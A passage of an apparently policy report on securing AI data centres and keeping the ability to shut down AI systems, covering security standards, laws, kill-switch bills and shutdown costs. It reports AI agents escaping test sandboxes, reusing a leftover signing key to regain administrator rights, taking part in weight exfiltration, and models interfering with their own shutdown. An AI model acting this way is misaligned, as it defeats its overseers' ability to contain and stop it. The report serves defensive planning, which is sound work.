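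This gap matters because Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for developers close to automating AI research. Models at such a site would write and run their own experiments outside the weight enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges, using code that has not passed a full human review. An agent that escaped its environment could corrupt research results or divert chips without sending anything across the air gap.

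The draft also doesn't specify which building rules would change if an owner wanted protection from sabotage and autonomous AI. For a threat from AI, the most useful addition would probably be a ban on any network path from the research environments to the cooling, power and door controls. The draft already has detailed rules for separating the weights from the rest of the network, and similar rules could cover the building's controls.

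Guo and Tomlinson suggest one measure that applies more directly to software. A technical mechanism would require a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. This could stop a single destructive command, but it would be less useful against small changes that each look harmless.

### Where ordinary standards fall short

Most data centres follow general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation checked how well the most common ones suit a site with a single owner and user that trains leading AI models. The standards it checked included several NIST frameworks, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, which auditors use to report on a company's controls. The foundation found that many of the requirements still apply, but that none of the standards was designed for AI training.

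Security staff at ordinary data centres look for attacks mainly in the traffic that enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators on an internal network that has no suitable inspection points, and there may be too much of it for the usual monitoring tools.

Checkpoints also get too little attention in the standards, although each one is a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends strict access controls on the systems that store checkpoints, and checks that nobody has altered the checkpoints themselves. It also recommends treating the control plane as the most sensitive network on the site, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster.

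Companies also lack common terms for incidents such as checkpoint tampering or sabotage of a training run. Without agreed terms and response plans, staff may have to decide during an attack whether to halt a very expensive run. The foundation recommends extending NIST's controls for high-impact systems until a dedicated standard exists. The SL5 draft does roughly this for the most demanding threats.

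The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that governments need to lead. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and input from 21 experts, proposes a standard that starts with today's best practices and later adds protection against states. Governments could require the standard when they buy services or approve exports, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.

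IAPS expects developers left to themselves to spend too little on security, because some of the harm from a theft could fall on national security or other companies. It also points out that adding protection to a finished building is harder and more expensive than including it from the start. Waiting for a perfect standard would therefore be costly while companies are building so many sites.

NIST has begun this work. The public could comment on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September 2026. Private companies would not have to follow even a final version. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for a wider standard. NIST also listed OT, construction, and physical and personnel security among the topics, the areas that Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves out.

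### Sites that only run finished models

SL5 may be easier to reach at a site that only runs finished models. Researchers change training code constantly, while a finished model can run on the same code for months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building sites specifically for this purpose. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses one-way links to control what passes between them. Engineers would include as few features as possible and use mathematical proofs to check that critical components follow their specifications.

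RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a site today. This is a big change from its 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible, but the new design has a narrower purpose, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND says these restrictions limit wider use, so it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Fixed software would make it harder for an attacker or a misbehaving model to install new programs, but it could delay repairs to newly discovered flaws. Emergency services would need to know how long a repair takes when few engineers are allowed to enter the building. RAND recommends a detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so the reliability of a working site is still unproven.

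### What developers say they have in place

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. They included two-person approval for access to the weights and preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Both resemble measures in the SL5 draft. But Anthropic aimed this protection mainly at attackers without a state's resources, and excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company.

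The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its proprietary technology on offline computers, used fingerprint scans at certain doors, and blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them. It also reported that the company had increased physical security at its data centres.

Blocking connections by default still leaves a way out if an exception can be exploited, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. OpenAI's test agents got out through the shared package server, which was exempt from the block. The incident involved test environments, so it does not show how well OpenAI protected its weights.

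The main changes Anthropic announced in August 2026 were wider monitoring and stronger controls over how employees run agents. Both were software measures, and they do not show whether an agent could reach the building's equipment.

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels as a guide. Its 2025 versions recommended stronger security for models that could greatly speed up AI research than for models with less worrying abilities. Outsiders can learn from these recommendations what Google considers appropriate, but not what security it has installed.

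All these accounts come from the companies or from people familiar with them. Outside auditors examine some developers' controls under SOC 2, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that SOC 2, among other standards, was not designed for AI training. A clean SOC 2 report reasonably suggests good general practice, but it is weak evidence that a developer is protected against attacks by a state.

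Independent assessments have been less favourable. IAPS judges that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a Gladstone AI paper makes the broader claim that every new US AI data centre is vulnerable. But "vulnerable" can mean anything from an unlocked door to a flaw that only a state could exploit.

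The SL5 Task Force's timetable also suggests that SL5 protection does not exist yet, since the group is still working to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The group's contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but according to the draft, taking part does not imply endorsement, so neither company has committed itself to the requirements.

### What the law requires

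Recent laws and bills set broad duties and leave most technical choices to companies. The table describes each as lawmakers adopted or introduced it.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, applicable to these models since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | A published framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights |
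| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Department of Defense and companies that supply it with AI | A physical and computer security framework for the department to apply through contracts |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 | Data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner | Management of security risks and reports of serious incidents |

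The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

Under the code, insider threats include models that try to copy themselves out or commit sabotage. Its measures include sandboxes around models and background checks for people with access to unreleased weights. It therefore goes further than the SL5 draft in naming a response to misaligned AI, but a sandbox is a fairly basic response, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests were also in sandboxes.

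SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but does not set a minimum level of security. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal all of a model's weights without the developer having to report it under that part of the law.

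IAPS wants wider reporting of security incidents to the US government, including near misses. It cites a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023, which the company did not report to the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone. Such reports would help governments warn other developers about the same method.

The US defence act could lead to stricter rules because the defence department can refuse to buy from companies that don't meet its framework, but it would have little effect on developers that do no defence work. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuous access to computing a national security priority, but data centres are not a separate critical infrastructure sector under US policy, so no single federal agency leads on their security.

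Britain classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This brought closer government support in emergencies but created no new legal duties. The bill would create such duties, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee the sector. The bill is the only one of the four measures in the table aimed mainly at data centre operators, so it is the most likely to cover cooling and power controls that a model's developer does not run.

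### The cost of the strictest measures

The strictest rules would slow research and routine repairs. Suppose a software fault stops the 50,000-accelerator cluster from the earlier example. Taking an extra day to test and sign the fix would waste 1.2 million accelerator-hours, or $2.4 million at $2 an hour. One such delay a month would cost about $29 million a year, roughly 2% of the price of the chips.

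Under the two-person rule, keeping two cleared people in a room around the clock takes more than eight full-time employees, twice as many as a single guard post. A large developer can afford this but may struggle to find enough qualified people.

For a leading developer, lost research time may be more serious than either expense. Protecting the ideas behind a model is especially disruptive because researchers remember them and discuss them at work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to these ideas. It found that the two lowest levels add little burden, but the two highest could require isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

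Developers' algorithmic ideas are valuable enough to attract spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance. At that rate, a rival two years behind could cut its computing needs to one eighth by stealing the missing ideas, even if the weights were perfectly protected. Developers can set different security levels for weights and ideas, and might reasonably accept a higher risk to the ideas to keep researchers productive.

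Private companies are also limited in how well they can check their staff. The SL5 draft proposes a detailed questionnaire modelled on the one for US government clearances, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs and a new check every 13 months. But companies can use only information that is legally available to them, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. Companies also have no settled way to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard.

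They suggest that companies may need government help with vetting, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law. This could slow recruitment and exclude some foreign researchers. It would not remove the risk either, since foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, according to IAPS.

None of the draft's building rules is designed to stop a drone. Shielded walls and double doors keep out intruders and contain radio signals, but the cooling equipment and power lines outside remain exposed. In the United States, federal law generally prevents private owners from jamming or shooting down a drone, so guards may be able to detect one but not stop it. The draft also requires each weight enclave to be kept in one building, which concentrates the computers that use the weights.

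## Could people on site still shut down an AI system?

Staff can stop an AI system by hand if it runs in one building, they can reach its racks, and they have permission to act. Unplugging its network cables or cutting its power works even if an intruder, or the system itself, has taken over every computer on the site. Neither affects a copy of the model that is already elsewhere.

### From ending a job to cutting the power

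The least disruptive way to shut down an AI system is to end its job. An engineer sends a command to the control plane, which stops the program and frees its chips. This takes seconds and leaves other work running. But an agent with administrator rights on the control plane could restart the job, or make a running job look as if it had stopped.

Engineers can also revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems. The agent keeps running but can reach fewer systems. Some tokens stay valid until they expire, even after an engineer disables the account. Staff can also revoke only the credentials they know about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights with a signing key that earlier agents had left behind.

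Disconnecting the external network stops the system from sending anything out or receiving instructions. Staff can do this by unplugging the cable, if they know which one it is, without relying on a firewall rule in software that an intruder may control. The system can still misuse the chips and files inside the building. If staff also unplug the connections between servers, a training run stalls.

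People on site can stop everything in the racks by cutting the power between the batteries and the racks. They should leave the cooling on until the chips are off. Switching off the grid supply isn't enough, because the site's batteries and generators take over. The weights remain on the disks after a shutdown, along with anything the agent installed, so engineers need to inspect the machines before restarting them.

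| Method | What keeps running | Through software | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the job | Other jobs, including any the agent started | Command to the control plane | None |
| Revoking credentials | The job itself | Command to the permission system | None |
| Disconnecting the network | The job, inside the building | Firewall rule | Unplugging cables |
| Cutting the power | Nothing in the racks | Command to a remotely switched power strip | Breaker or emergency button |

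Models have interfered with their own shutdown in some tests, so operators should have at least one way to shut a system down that doesn't rely on software the model can reach.

### Why trusted staff need a way in

In an emergency, a person near the racks may be the only one who can still stop the machines, so giving trusted staff access is a safety measure, even though site security normally treats anyone near the racks as a risk. An intruder who controls the door software could lock those staff out. Fire rules generally require that people can leave a room when the electronic locks fail, but they don't guarantee that an engineer can get in.

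Strong security can delay the owner's staff even when there is no attacker. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Engineers couldn't repair the network remotely because their emergency connection had also failed, so the company sent people to the data centres. It later said this took extra time because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to change even with physical access.

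Mechanical keys, clearly labelled breakers and printed instructions would avoid much of this delay. They are cheap, but somebody has to be close enough to use them in time, and an engineer who lives 40 minutes away can't stop a theft that takes 13 minutes.

An AI developer that rents its space needs to agree in advance with the building's owner on who can order a shutdown and how site staff will verify the order. Staff would stop most impostors by calling back on a known number, over a telephone line that doesn't use the site's network.

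### One person or two

A shutdown button that is easy to use can also be misused. A resentful employee or an intruder in the data hall could press it, and an attacker might talk a guard into pressing it over the phone. Many data halls already have an emergency power-off button to protect people from fire and electric shock. Accidental presses have caused outages, so owners often put a cover over the button.

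Requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes sabotage harder but slows the response to an emergency. NIST recommends dual authorisation against insider threats but warns about using it where safety depends on an immediate response, and that warning applies to AI shutdowns too. NIST leaves each organisation to decide which risk is greater.

In factories, one worker can press an emergency stop without asking anyone, so a machine can be stopped quickly. International standards for machinery require the stop to work at any time. The button stays in until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. A data centre could adapt this by letting one person stop a cluster but requiring two to restart it.

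The standards also let a machine brake to a controlled stop before it loses power. A training cluster could similarly have 60 seconds to save a checkpoint, as long as a local timer enforces the limit and no software can extend it. If someone is stealing the weights, staff should disconnect the network first and not wait for the checkpoint.

Wrongly shutting down a data centre costs more than wrongly stopping a lathe, but often less than owners may fear. Suppose the 50,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example takes six hours to restart. That wastes 300,000 accelerator-hours, or $600,000 at $2 an hour. If 20 people can reach the switch, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a year (the rate used earlier for theft), the yearly chance of misuse is about 2%.

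- Expected cost with one person: 0.02 × $600,000 ≈ $12,000 a year
- Chance of misuse if two must conspire: 190 possible pairs × 0.001² ≈ 0.02% a year

Requiring a second person to approve a shutdown saves about $12,000 a year. If finding that person takes ten minutes during a data theft, 750 gigabytes can leave over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in that time. On these figures, one person should be able to stop a training cluster. The argument is weaker if a sudden loss of power would damage the equipment, or if a saboteur can press the button again after every restart. Separate switches for each cluster would limit how much one person can shut down and avoid removing a whole campus's demand from the grid at once.

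### Thirteen minutes or nine days

How fast staff have to act against a theft depends on the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits.

- At 10 gigabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- At 10 megabits a second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

Suppose an alarm sounds when 5% of the weights have left, and an engineer needs five minutes to reach the cable and unplug it.

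| | 10 gigabits a second | 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the alarm | 40 seconds | 11 hours |
| Time to disconnect | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time left to decide | 7 minutes 40 seconds | 8.8 days |

A trained person on duty who can act alone could shut the system down in less than eight minutes, but that is not enough time to gather managers on a call. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of its alert, which was quick, but 4.5 terabytes of data could leave in an hour at the faster speed.

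At the slower speed, managers could meet, call in outside experts and still stop the transfer, which is another reason for the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data. But the extra days help only if somebody notices the theft. Hugging Face detected its intruders within three days, by which time about a third of the terabyte would have gone at that speed. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents' part in the attack, and almost all the data would have gone by then.

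A thief can also shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely, in four bits instead of 16. This cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The transfer would then take about 3 minutes at the faster speed or 2.3 days at the slower one. At the faster speed, it would finish before anyone could make the five-minute walk to the cable, so only an automatic disconnection would work.

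### What a local cut-off leaves running

Vox pointed out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. If one site goes offline, the software that distributes users' requests may send them to another. The developer can withdraw the model everywhere, but only by sending commands through its own control plane. Shutting the model down by hand would take trusted people at every site.

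Copies outside the developer's control are harder to stop. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs in data centres, on laptops and on phones, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Her point applies best to small models, because a model with terabytes of weights needs powerful servers, which narrows the search. A thief could still rent those servers under a false name.

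A cloud site may run one AI system alongside thousands of other customers' jobs, and a switch that cuts power to the whole hall stops them all. The strikes on Yandex took banking apps and shops offline along with the company's own services, and an emergency shutdown of a similar site could do the same. Putting the most capable models on separate racks, with their own power and network switches, would make a local shutdown much less harmful to everyone else.

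Stopping an AI system can do harm if people depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose workflows overnight, and that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could cause economic damage. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are most exposed, because more of them depend on the same few models. If a hospital or utility uses a model for urgent work and has no fallback, staff may have good reason to hesitate before shutting it down. These organisations need a fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure, and they need to practise using it.

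### Plans for losing control

Staff also need to know when to use the switch. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommends that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

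Governments have begun to include the risk of losing control of AI in their rules and plans. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, note that both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require developers to assess and reduce threats from loss of control. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Technicians on site would still need specific instructions for cutting the power, which a legal duty or a listing in an emergency plan does not provide.

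A crisis exercise at RAND showed how slowly a government might decide to shut down an AI system. Participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in the game. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*. Staff at a data centre can unplug a cable before anyone has identified the attacker, because this stops the traffic whether a person or an AI system is behind it.

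In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which people could regain control, but only with extreme losses, from those in which they could not regain it. An emergency response would come too late for the second kind, so he calls for immediate investment in making society harder for an AI system to attack.

### Stopping a system that has spread worldwide

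In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined for RAND three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread around the world. He found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Strong pulses cover a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that the contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large computing sites may be especially well shielded. The attack could wreck the power grid that people need in order to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable.

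Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but the internet has few central points of failure. Withdrawing its main routes would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses seems more feasible to Vermeer, because American organisations run nine of the 12 sets of central servers. Even then, most lookups would continue for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

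An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and they would have to organise this without the internet while payments, public safety and industrial controls were failing.

The remaining option is to release other AI tools against the rogue system. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, while another would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work and less destructive than the alternatives, but they are speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat the rogue system might also escape human control.

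He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his pessimism does not apply to them. He thinks they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where people can identify specific targets. His conclusions strengthen the case for early action on site, because the options become much worse once a system has spread.

### Laws that would require an off switch

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these operators to be able to stop the system, cut off users' access to it and suspend particular accounts.

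After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use these powers. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need. Lieu argues that governments currently have no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The bill would therefore require the department to consider both gradual steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving its users to an older version, and the risk to critical infrastructure.

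The text does not specify whether the shutdown has to work when an intruder controls the company's network or control plane. A company might comply by providing only a software command, which an AI agent could block. The department could fix this in its rules by requiring companies to have a manual shutdown method and test it regularly.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The exclusion is serious because most of the known break-ins by AI agents have come from developers' own tests.

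Critics disagree about who should control a kill switch and whether it would help. Republican senator John Kennedy wants companies, not the government, to control it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches under human control, while Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers them "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. But monitoring cannot replace a way to stop the system. In June 2026, OpenAI's alert worked, but the agents continued because nobody ended the test.

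Kennedy tried in September to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He had asked for unanimous consent, so any one senator could block the bill, and the result is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote. Lieu's bill was still in committee on 26 November. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but President Trump had threatened before the election to veto their legislation (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

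In Australia, an independent member of parliament introduced a bill in September that would require shutdown mechanisms and pause the building of new AI data centres. It had not become law when the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reported on it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed giving British ministers emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026)). This is a good objection to relying on a national switch against a model that runs abroad, but it is much less convincing for a system running in a British data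 centre and interfering with the equipment there.
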